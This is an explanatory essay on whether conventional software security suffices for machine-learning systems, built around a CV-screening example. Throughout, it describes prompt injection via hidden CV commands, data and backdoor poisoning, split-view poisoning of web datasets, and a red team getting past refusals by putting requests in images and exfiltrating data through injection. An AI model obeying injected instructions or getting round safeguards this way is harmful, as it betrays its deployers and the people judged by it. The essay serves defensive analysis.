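# Is code security practice enough for machine-learning systems?

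## What does a machine-learning system contain, and what does code security practice protect?

In machine learning, people make software by giving a computer examples, from which it works out a rule for turning inputs into outputs. Spam filters, fraud checks and chatbots all depend on such rules. A machine-learning system consists of the data the rule came from, the files that store it, and the ordinary programs that pass it inputs and act on its outputs.

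Those ordinary programs need protection like any others, and code security practice has established methods for this: code review, scanning, dependency control, signing, access control, input validation and patching. Specialists disagree about whether these methods are enough for machine-learning systems. Some hold that such a system is software, so established practice is enough, or at least comes first. Others hold that training data, model files, training pipelines and changing inputs open routes of attack that these methods were not designed to address. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), partly supports both views. It describes AI as software that inherits many weaknesses of the software supply chain, but adds that AI's statistical, data-based nature also opens routes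 of attack beyond those that traditional software faces.

### How training produces a model

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given an input x, it returns an output f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the weights. The developer chooses the form of the function, called its architecture, and training sets the values in θ. AI Sweden's *Understanding AI security* lists three ingredients of training: training data, an architecture and a training algorithm.

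Take the simplest case, in which the developer has collected n examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with the answer yᵢ that the model ought to give. A loss function ℓ expresses as a number how far the model's answer lies from the right one. The algorithm searches for weights that make the average loss small:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

It starts from random values and proceeds in small steps. At each step it works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

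θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

The step size η is a hyperparameter, a setting the developer fixes for the training run. After many thousands of steps, the developer stops the run and saves θ to disk.

Training produces the numbers in a model file. People write the architecture and the training loop, often in a few hundred lines, but neither contains the rule that the finished model applies. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) explains that developers therefore no longer change a program's logic directly, but change the things from which the algorithm derives the logic and train again. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) cites earlier work on quality assurance that makes the same point, that control passes from source code to data. In an ordinary program, a rule such as "reject applicants without a driving licence" is in a line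 that anyone with access can find, read and delete, but a trained model can have a tendency with the same effect without containing any such line.

Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, are trained in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. The amount of text is enormous, and it is mostly from the internet and of low quality. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of the developer's computing power. The developer then fine-tunes the pre-trained weights on a much smaller set of good answers. Often, in a last stage, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer.

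### A company that screens CVs

A company that receives thousands of job applications a year may want software to sort them. NIST (2026) uses this example in a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI. The system scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening, and the organisation updates the model after interviews and hires. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that uses a large language model. The system gives the model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the CV.

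The company in the running example combines the two. It begins by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for others to use. The download is a folder of files called the model artefact. The 8 billion weights take up nearly all the space, about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. The folder also contains a configuration file that gives the dimensions of the architecture, a tokenizer that converts text into numbers and back, and a template that lays out instructions and user text in the order the model needs.

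The company then adds its own data, ten years of past applications, each labeled as rejected, interviewed or hired. Its engineers write a short training script that relies on open-source libraries for most of the work, and they fine-tune the model on rented machines. This produces a new set of weights that nobody outside the company has seen. The engineers test the model on applications kept out of training, choose the score above which a candidate goes to a human recruiter, and package the files for release.

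When the system is in use, an applicant uploads a PDF through a web form. One program extracts the text and another joins it to the company's instruction. The model computes a score, and a third program queues the application or sends a rejection. Some months later, the personnel department knows how the new hires turned out, and the engineers add those cases to the training data and retrain the model.

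The public can therefore affect this system in two ways, because a CV is an input when it arrives and may become a training example at the next update. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), NIST's companion to its general framework for secure software development, warns that models, their weights and the data around them can form closed loops of this kind, which an attacker can manipulate. Applicants have an interest in the outcome, and some hide commands to the model in their CVs, a form of prompt injection. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports on a study of this practice in 200,000 real CVs.

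Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who work at Intel, sort what an attacker might go after into eight types of asset. In the CV screener they look like this:

| Type of asset | In the CV screener |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The text of the CV and the company's instruction |
| Outputs | The score |
| Output details | Confidence figures, or reasons given for the score |
| Datasets | Past applications with their outcomes, including those kept for testing |
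| Model parameters | The weights, as downloaded and after fine-tuning |
| Validation and monitoring criteria | The error rate that the engineers will accept, and on which cases |
| Validation and monitoring results | Test reports and records of where the model fails |
| Hyperparameters | Step size, length of training, choices about the architecture |

Control over one asset gives some influence over others. Someone who can make any change to the training set can influence the model, and someone who can make any change to an input can influence the output, though in each case with less control than direct access would give. Source code has no row of its own. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count flaws in the surrounding hardware and software as a separate group of vulnerabilities, which an attacker can use to reach the assets.

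### What the conventional controls take for granted

A conventional control is a safeguard designed for ordinary software and IT systems. NIST keeps a large catalogue of these controls. In its draft for predictive AI, NIST assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's standard controls for a moderate-impact system, and considers which of them need extra guidance. Each control depends on an assumption about what it protects, and in ordinary software that assumption is usually safe enough to leave unstated.

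In a code review, a second programmer reads a proposed change before it enters the product. If a colleague added a line that gives extra points to graduates of one university, the reviewer would see it and could ask about it. Static analysis tools do related work at scale by tracing the paths a program could take, without running it. Booth and colleagues want all source code evaluated for vulnerabilities before use, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. These checks are useful because source code largely determines what a program will do, and reviewers assume they can work out the program's behaviour by reading it.

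Scanners search for things people have already described, such as byte patterns from known malware, library versions with published flaws, or function calls known to be risky. Anyone who relies on a scan assumes that harmful content has a recognisable form.

Nearly all programs rely on outside components, so security teams also control these dependencies. They keep an inventory of every outside component and its version, called a software bill of materials, and take components only from sources they have vetted. When a flaw in a library is reported, the team checks the inventory to see which products use that library. This works only if the inventory lists everything that a product's behaviour depends on.

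Signing lets users detect whether someone altered a file on its way from the publisher. The publisher computes a hash, a short digest that in practice changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. The user's computer recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the publisher's public key. A match shows that this is the file the publisher signed, but the user still assumes that the signed version is good. In guidance on AI supply chains issued jointly with agencies of seven other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) points out that the check establishes integrity only against the source, so a file altered before publication still has a valid signature.

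During a build, a compiler translates source code into the program that a computer runs. An attacker who controls the build machine can add something that no reviewer of the source would see. Reproducible builds guard against this by having several parties build the same source with the same tools and settings and compare hashes. If the hashes agree, a single compromised machine cannot have altered the result unnoticed. This check assumes that the same inputs give the same output, down to the last bit. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends reproducible builds for models as well, with developers releasing components and build instructions so that users can assemble and verify the model themselves. A related measure is attestation, a signed statement that a given step ran on given inputs and produced a given output.

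Access control determines who may read or change what. Under the rule of least privilege, each account has only the rights its task requires, and NIST applies this rule to services, models and pipelines as well as human users. At the company, three engineers might have permission to alter the scoring program. The administrator who set this up assumes that only people with permission to change the system can change its behaviour.

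The best-known success of input validation is the defence against SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written program passes them to the database as part of its own query. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the program's command and the user's data separately. David C explains that the database engine can then never interpret the input as an instruction. Simpler forms of validation check that a date field contains a date, or that an upload is a PDF smaller than five megabytes. In every case the programmer has to specify in advance, in terms a machine can check, which input is bad or which is good.

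Patching comes last, when the other controls have failed to prevent a flaw. The maintainers trace the flaw to specific lines of code, rewrite them, test that the rest still works, and publish a new version for users to install. Public lists of vulnerabilities and regular security updates depend on this routine. It assumes that a flaw has a location and that a change there removes it.

### The attacks in NIST's taxonomy

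Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They treat predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The CV screener falls under both headings, since it uses a generative model for a predictive task. These are the main classes:

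- In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong; the altered input is an adversarial example.
- In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, to make the model worse in general or to change its answer in chosen cases.
- In backdoor poisoning, the attacker arranges for the model to misbehave only when an input contains a chosen trigger.
- In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's parameters, for instance by publishing a doctored model for others to download.
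- In privacy attacks on training data, the attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct records, to learn whether a given record was among them, or to infer properties of the whole set.
- In model extraction, the attacker uses queries to obtain information about the model itself, such as its architecture or parameters.
- In energy-latency attacks, the attacker sends inputs that cost the system unusual amounts of time or computing power.
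- In direct prompting attacks, a user writes prompts that override a generative model's instructions, get round its restrictions or bring out its hidden instructions.
- In indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in a document or web page that the model will process on someone else's behalf.

Attackers aim to disrupt a service, corrupt its results or extract private information. With generative models, they may also aim to enable uses that the owner has tried to prevent. For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish six capabilities that an attacker may have. One is control of the source code. The others are control of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters or the data the model receives in use, and the ability to query the model. An applicant to the company controls one input, which may become a training example when the model is retrained.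 The publisher of the base model has had control of all its weights.

This list covers only part of what goes wrong in practice, because Vassilev and colleagues include only attacks that exploit the statistical side of machine learning. They leave attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Copying a model's weights from an unpatched server, for example, is an attack on a machine-learning system, but that kind of theft is outside their scope, however common it is.

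### The assumptions to be tested

Applied to the CV screener, the assumptions behind the conventional controls become claims that evidence can support or refute:

- Behaviour is legible in the source. An engineer who reads all the code will know how the screener treats a CV.
- Harmful content has a recognisable form. A clean scan of the downloaded folder means a clean model.
- The inventory is complete. The bill of materials names everything that shapes the scores.
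- The signer's version is good. With a valid signature from its publisher, the base model is fit to build on.
- The same inputs give the same output. A second run of the training script on the same applications produces the same weights.
- Permission marks out who can change behaviour. Nobody but the three engineers can alter how the system scores.
- Bad input admits of a specification. The company can write down in advance which CVs its software should refuse.
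- A flaw has a location. When the screener misjudges a certain sort of CV, there is a place to repair, and the repair leaves everything else as it was.

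## Why do some specialists say that AI security is software security, and do real attacks bear them out?

Even if all eight of those assumptions were false for the CV screener, it would matter little in practice if attackers rarely targeted the model. Many security specialists believe something like this. Heather Adkins, vice president of security engineering at Google, said "AI is just software" on a panel at the RSA Conference, a large annual meeting of the security industry. She added that many of the techniques of the last thirty years also apply to AI, according to Decipher's *AI Security ‘Is a Software Problem’*.

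### Three claims behind one slogan

The strongest reading of "AI security is software security" is the sufficiency claim, that existing practice is enough as it stands. If so, a company that reviews its code, patches its servers and controls access properly has also secured its machine-learning system. The adaptation claim is that existing practice is enough once adapted, for instance by adding datasets to the inventory of components. The priority claim is only that companies should address ordinary weaknesses first, however much work remains afterwards.

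At the CV company, an engineer who believed in sufficiency would patch the servers and stop. An engineer who believed in adaptation would also ask who can add applications to the training data. One who believed only in priority would patch the servers this year and might hire a specialist in adversarial examples next year. Adkins's words are consistent with all three views, because "a lot of" the old techniques could mean nearly all of them or half.

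Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are more specific. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023), they also call AI a type of software system, and they complain that AI engineers keep skipping standard practices and creating problems for later. They want these engineers to start with existing best practice, which is the priority claim. They also write that data management for AI differs in important ways from data management for other software, and that some practices will need augmenting, which is a form of adaptation. But they don't accept sufficiency, because they expect problems specific to AI to remain even after all this work, such as inputs that hide an object from security-camera software. They consider these conceptually similar to the familiar problem of bad input, but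 different in practice. CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* page takes the same position, and NIST too expects the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who lectures at Harvard, argues in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020) that software security should take priority. He expects most attacks on machine-learning systems to come through the conventional software around the model, but says this is no reason to ignore the security of the model itself.

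The slogan was still in use in 2025 and 2026. Axios' *Cybersecurity 101 still applies in the AI world* (2025) recommends basic tools that companies already pay for, such as multifactor authentication, for the cases it discusses. It quotes Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud, who complains that companies treat AI tools with less rigour than their other systems. His complaint is about neglect, so it supports putting ordinary security first. *Why AI Security Is Just Application Security* (2026), by Viswanath Chirravuri of the technology company Thales, uses the slogan as its title but also says that application security now has to fight on two fronts at once. *Inheriting the Receipts*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, comes closest to saying that software security is enough. It tells companies that AI needs no new security paradigm because the established pillars still apply and still do "most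 of the work", which leaves some of the work to other measures.

None of these writers quite claims that existing practice is enough without changes. The dispute is about how much it needs to change, and whether attacks on the model are common enough to justify the effort.

### The argument from the weakest link

Lai and Spring and Schneier give overlapping arguments for priority. Put together, they run roughly like this:

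1. A machine-learning system is software, running on computers that attackers already know how to break into.
2. An attacker takes the easiest route to the goal.
3. Breaking into the host gives the attacker whatever fooling the model would give.
4. At present, breaking into the host is easier.
5. So defenders should secure the conventional parts first.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, and AI systems rely on a large amount of ordinary code to which conventional security controls apply. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects that an organisation might use to build and run an AI system. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which in turn pull in others, for a total of 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code.

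Cesarano and Monperrus reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Adkins. They separate files whose behaviour people can work out by reading them, such as scripts and configuration, from trained files such as weights, whose behaviour nobody can work out that way. In their view, the mechanisms that protect the integrity of the first kind of file do not carry over to the weights. So premise 1 is true but doesn't settle much, because a method can suit most of the files in a system and still fail on the one that determines who gets an interview.

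Schneier illustrates premise 3 with an experiment in which researchers 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labeled a gun from every angle. An intruder who got into the system could simply swap the labels "turtle" and "gun", and even a classifier that resisted every adversarial example would give the wrong answer. He also argues that if attackers can steal a model by sending it carefully chosen queries, they can copy it more easily from the computer that stores it. Lai and Spring argue similarly that an attacker who wants to change a model's outputs can also do so by compromising the underlying system.

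This shows that a breach is enough to cause the harm, but not that one is necessary. An applicant who hides a command in a CV and gets a high score has harmed the company without breaking into anything. Premise 3 therefore gives the company a good reason to protect its servers, but no reason to think that protecting them will prevent manipulated scores.

The easiest route depends on who is attacking, which complicates Premise 2, even though it sounds like common sense. A criminal group with a stock of working exploits may find the server easiest to attack. Most job applicants couldn't break into a server, so their easiest route is to edit their CV, which any of them can do.

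Schneier himself raises the best objection, using an analogy with cryptography. Academics have broken many ciphers on paper, but attackers seldom bother with the mathematics because the computers and people around a cipher are much weaker. He thinks attacks on machine-learning systems will mostly follow the same pattern. But he also notes that some attacks on ciphers are passive. An eavesdropper can collect everyone's encrypted traffic and work on it later, whereas a hacker has to attack one target at a time. Attacks on a model fall somewhere in between. The attacker uses the system as its owner intended, but for a different purpose, which is much safer than breaking into a network. This may also scale better than hacking. One wording that fools the CV screener could work for a thousand applicants, and an applicant who gets caught probably risks little more than a rejection.

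An attacker's choice of target depends partly on the risk of getting caught, which can be lower for the model than for the server, even when the server has known vulnerabilities.

The weakest part of a system can also change. In 2020, Schneier expected models to become more secure as the science matured, leaving the surrounding software as the permanent weak point. But in an October 2025 essay, he and Barath Raghavan argue that AI agents, systems in which a language model takes actions on a user's behalf, run on untrusted data and use unverified tools, so an attacker can interfere with every stage of their decisions. Slashdot's *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?* summarises their conclusion that designers can have only two of fast, smart and secure, and have to build integrity in from the start. A passage quoted in *OODA Loops and Setec Astronomy* (2025) attributes the problem to the old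 assumption that a system can trust its inputs and outputs.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), an essay published by Lawfare, treats prompt injection as the first step of a longer attack and describes such attacks as a distinct class of malware. A kill chain, a conventional tool of security analysis, divides an intrusion into steps so that a defender who fails to stop one can still stop a later one. The essay lists seven steps: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and action on the objective. The attacker comes in through the model, although in 2020 Schneier expected most attacks to come in other ways. Most of the remaining steps would be familiar to any network defender, which puts the essay close to the adaptation claim.

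### Two routes into the CV screener

Suppose premise 4 is true and conventional breaches are much the likelier danger. A simple calculation shows how far this takes the argument.

Say the CV company can come to harm in two ways in a given year. With probability p, someone breaches a server. With probability q, someone attacks the model by way of its inputs or its training data. Let p be 30% and q be 5%. These figures are invented, and for the moment the two events are independent and equally bad. The company escapes only if neither happens, so its total risk R is

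R = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 33.5%

| What the company does | Breach (p) | Model attack (q) | Total risk (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 5% | 33.5% |
| Halves the risk of a breach | 15% | 5% | 19.25% |
| Removes the risk to the model | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Cuts the risk of a breach to 2% | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |

On these figures, the company should start with its servers. Halving the risk of a breach takes 14.25 percentage points off the total, while even a perfect defence of the model, which no one can supply, would take off 3.5.

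Once it has done so thoroughly, most of the remaining risk comes through the model. In the last row, the 6.9% consists of a 4.9% chance of a model attack alone, a 1.9% chance of a breach alone and a 0.1% chance of both. Better patching can't reduce this much further. The formula can be rewritten as R = q + p(1 − q), so even if p fell to zero, the company would still face the 5%. Even if software security should come first, it doesn't follow that it is enough.

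In practice, the two routes are seldom independent. Some controls reduce both risks. If fewer people can write to the company's storage, fewer can alter either the scoring program or the training data. But attackers who can't break into the server may attack the model instead. If q doubled to 10% as p fell to 2%, the total would be 11.8%, still far below where the company started but well above the 6.9% it would be if q stayed at 5%. The two harms may also differ in size. A stolen database of applicants could harm the company more than a few undeserved interviews, and a screener that someone has secretly skewed for two years could do more harm than either.

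### How attackers get in

The remaining issue is whether premise 4 is true, which is an empirical question. Much of the research on attacks concerns methods that use gradients, the calculations that training uses to adjust a model's weights. An attacker with full access to a model can use gradients to find the small change to an input that misleads the model most.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for attackers who do compute gradients. They found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. They then got data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, fake websites that imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training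 data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest by hand and found tricks that have been around for decades. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) puts this subset at 100 pages and mentions cropping, masking and stretching logos among the tricks.

The study is good evidence that simple tricks work, but it would miss some successful attacks because its pages came from the queue of cases in which the detector's result was uncertain. A page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence would not have been in the queue, and a careful attacker using gradients would aim for that result.

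The phishing pages support the claim that attackers don't compute gradients, but people wrongly use them to argue that attackers don't target models. An attacker who stretches a logo does no mathematics but still attacks the model. The page can get through even if the detector's servers are fully patched and its code has no bugs.

Apruzzese and colleagues would reply that the model is only one part of the system attackers face. They describe Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The early layers, some of which use no machine learning, block attacks at scale, such as those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The spammer gets no immediate answer and may not know that a model was involved. Ordinary engineering around a model can make it much harder to attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*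 (2023) takes a similar view. It reviews supposedly real attacks, drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and considers how system design could have reduced the risk. In some of these cases, academics attacked a system without malice, and it is unclear who would want to repeat the attack for gain.

Researchers have also measured the attacker's effort oddly, by counting queries to the model. In a 2021 competition, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to hand in their solution, while the team in third place needed 608 and handed in first. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that time matters more to an attacker than queries. They also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021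 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already doubted that the standard laboratory test, which counts how many altered test images a model still classifies correctly, is very relevant to systems in use.

Nobody has produced a counterexample to the finding about gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS: Is Less More?* (2026) repeats the finding for systems that detect network intrusions, but the paper cites Apruzzese and co-authors for the point, so it adds little independent evidence.

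Microsoft's experience covers more kinds of system. Its AI red team, a group of employees who attack the company's products as an adversary would, had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple methods often worked at least as well as gradient-based ones. They also describe two problems that no change to the model would have fixed. The first was an ordinary software flaw in an application that processed video with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video tool. An attacker could have used a specially made video file to make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders should never reach. Microsoft updated the component and isolated it from the network. The second was a leak in how a chatbot service transmitted its data, and other researchers used it to reconstruct encrypted replies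 from the lengths of the tokens.

Other cases went through the model. One model that accepts both images and text usually refused when testers typed requests for help with illegal activity, but often complied when they put similar requests into an image. In another operation, the testers used prompt injection to discover internal functions, used it again to get the system to write a script that called them, and then ran the script to take private data. This attack used both routes, because the testers got in through the model but the damage depended on what the surrounding software allowed the script to do.

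Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that this second group of weaknesses will persist. Better filtering and training can reduce the risk but not remove it, so they think a designer has to assume that a language model given untrusted input may produce any output. They still hope that prompt injection can be largely contained, as layered defences have done with the buffer overflow, a memory error that was a widespread problem in software in the early 2000s.

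Their paper presents lessons and case studies but does not count weaknesses by type, and red teams choose what to attack. The paper shows that both routes were open in the products of a large, well-funded software company, but it provides little evidence of which one criminals prefer.

### What practitioners have met

Surveys come closer to a count. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four, or 17.3%, said yes, and the researchers sorted their descriptions:

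- Five were attacks on machine learning, three by evasion and two by poisoning.
- Four were conventional attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- Six were data breaches, which the researchers assumed, without being sure, had nothing to do with machine learning.
- Nine were blank or too vague to classify.

People often cite this survey for the low figure of five in 139, or 3.6%, but comparing the five with the 24 cases is more useful. Attacks on machine learning made up about a fifth of the 24 if none of the nine unclear cases involved the model, and more than half if all nine did. The survey doesn't show where in that range the true share lies, and five cases are little evidence. Two of the three evasion cases concerned errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents themselves doubted that anyone had acted on purpose.

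Two of the descriptions would worry the CV company. One respondent reported that users were sending spam to improve their chances in a job search. Another reported that people hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. Any access-control system would have treated the labellers' actions as permitted.

Before naming any particular attack, the researchers also asked respondents what worried them most. They counted 35 mentions of conventional security problems and 21 of attacks on machine learning. Another 52 answers concerned data, but many were so vague that they could have fit either group. One practitioner agreed with the priority claim, and thought that traditional attacks were still the most prevalent. About 35 of the 139 respondents were academics without industry experience, so the survey may understate how often attacks happen.

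A later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners what access outsiders had to their systems. Only 6.6% said that their training data were publicly accessible. In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could both inspect the model and send it inputs, as the classic gradient attack requires. In 34.6%, they had the access needed for attacks that don't require seeing inside the model. Nearly half of practitioners (48.1%) fine-tuned a third-party model, as the CV company did, which gave the original model's maker a chance to influence the fine-tuned version.

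The researchers compared these answers with published attacks and found that many of the attacks assumed more access than an attacker is likely to have. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that an attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, but few respondents drew that share of their data from public sources. The results suggest that laboratory studies overstate how exposed a typical system is, though every type of attack the researchers considered was possible in some of the systems.

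### Compromised packages

The best-documented incidents involving AI software are conventional software attacks. On 4 December 2024, for example, attackers published a malicious version of Ultralytics, an AI library with almost 60 million downloads. They published it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which programmers install Python libraries. They had got into the project's automated build process through a previously reported script-injection flaw, according to Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). The malicious version installed a cryptocurrency miner on users' machines.

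PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) counts four affected versions of the Ultralytics package and finds no flaw in PyPI. The attackers compromised the build process, then obtained a token that let them publish. Gooding's *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (2024) adds that the project had failed to replace tokens after the first compromise. (Cache poisoning is tampering with stored build files and is unrelated to data poisoning.) Users noticed that the published code differed from the code on GitHub and that their processors were running at 100%. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) report in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the malicious packages were available for over 12 hours.

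Code security practice covers every part of this incident. The mining program did not depend on machine learning and would have worked just as well in a charting library. Fixing the known flaw or quickly replacing the tokens would have helped, and the signed build records let PyPI audit the attack afterwards.

A similar attack hit LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call many different language models, in early 2026. Cesarano and Monperrus report that a compromised dependency in its build process let attackers publish a release that stole cloud credentials and other keys. *How Do We Prevent AI Agents from Going Rogue?* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI software. The attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a server and continued with captured credentials.

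These incidents strongly support the priority claim. The CV company's training script relies on open-source libraries, and a malicious release of any of them could give an attacker access to its cloud account, which holds the applications, the weights and the scoring program. The attacker could also add training examples. Good dependency control is therefore part of protecting the model.

### Why such counts favour conventional attacks

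Most known incidents are conventional attacks, partly because conventional attacks get noticed. The Ultralytics attackers left behind published code that didn't match its source, build records and thousands of overworked processors. An intruder on a server leaves log entries, and stolen credentials turn up in places their owners have never been.

Someone who poisons training data may leave none of these traces. If the poisoned examples look like the others and arrive by the usual channel, the logs record an ordinary update. The model then passes its tests, because the testers don't know which trigger to look for. When it later misjudges a case, the mistake looks like an ordinary error. At the CV company, a recruiter would see one more candidate with a surprisingly high score. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that AI systems tend to degrade silently instead of crashing, and that the usual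 monitoring, which tracks speed and error rates, can't trace a change in behaviour to its cause.

The distortion could be large. Suppose that 100 attacks take place, 80 on conventional software and 20 on models, and that victims detect 90% of the attacks on software and 10% of those on models. The record then contains 72 attacks on software and 2 on models, so attacks on models make up under 3% of the record when they were really 20% of all attacks. These detection rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect attacks on their machine-learning systems or respond to them, which suggests that the real detection rate for attacks on models was low.

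Other errors make attacks on models look more common than they are. Catalogues include attacks that researchers have published but no criminal has tried. Respondents may report an ordinary failure as an attack, as perhaps happened with the self-driving vehicles. Evasion is also easier to notice than poisoning, because the altered input passes through the system and someone may keep a copy. But none of this makes up for the missing records of successful poisoning. The known incidents are good evidence that conventional attacks on AI systems are common, but they give little reason to conclude that attacks on models are rare.

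The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper says that real attackers don't compute gradients, but near the end of their conference slides they ask whether attackers do and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." They call for forensic research on adversarial examples, so that an investigator who finds a strange input could tell whether someone had calculated it.

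## Can training data be secured the way source code is?

Training data largely determine how a model behaves, so it seems reasonable to protect them with the same controls as source code. How well those controls work depends mostly on where the data come from.

### How poisoned examples change a model

Suppose the CV company holds 50,000 past applications, and 250 of them mention a professional society that doesn't exist and carry the label "hired". Perhaps a labeller with a grudge put them there. Training on each of the 250 strengthens the model's link between the society's name and a high score, because a stronger link lowers the loss. None of the other 49,750 applications mentions the society, so training on them doesn't weaken the link. The finished model gives a high score to anyone who names the society, and scores everyone else much as it would have without the 250 applications.

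Nobody altered the training script or broke into a machine, so a code review would find nothing wrong. The company's tests may not help either, because if some of the 250 are among the applications held out for testing, the model will give the answers marked as correct in their labels, and its test results will improve slightly.

### Links whose contents can change

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an outsider could gain that ability. One way exploits how curators distribute large image datasets. Storing billions of images is expensive, and sharing copies raises copyright and privacy problems, so curators often publish only a list of web addresses with captions. Anyone who trains on the dataset downloads the images from the original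 sites, perhaps years later. The list stays fixed, but whoever controls a site can change what an address returns, and anyone can buy a domain name after it expires.

Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different content at the same address. For $60 at 2023 prices, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. New datasets were exposed too. Collecting the images for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so by the day it came out, domains hosting 0.1% of them had already expired and could be bought for under $1,000 in total.

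To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. They counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. The buyer of a domain controls the image but not the caption, so they picked images whose existing captions suited the attack. After they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the trained model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time.

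Wikipedia has a related weakness. People who build datasets use snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia takes on fixed days and in a predictable order. An edit made just before an article is copied goes into the snapshot and stays there even after volunteers remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but they estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring editing limits and bans. They suggest that Wikipedia hold each snapshot back and apply corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. By their figures, editors revert about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day.

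### What a hash check stops, and what it costs

Carlini and colleagues propose an ordinary security control against split-view poisoning. The curator publishes a SHA-256 hash of each image along with the list, and the user's download program discards any image that doesn't match. Someone who later buys the domain therefore can't substitute a different image. As with signed software, the check doesn't catch an image that was already poisoned when the curator collected it.

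Checking hashes also rejects harmless changes, because a website that resizes or re-encodes an image changes its hash. The researchers had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, and downloaded the images again in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, though most of the changes were probably harmless. In LAION-400M, the researchers found about 183 million altered images, and none of the few thousand domains they investigated appeared malicious.

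Software registries rarely have this problem, because they keep the original file of every version. When a package fails its hash check, the engineer can fetch the original. Most images on the web have no such archive, so the user has to do without the image or accept it unchecked.

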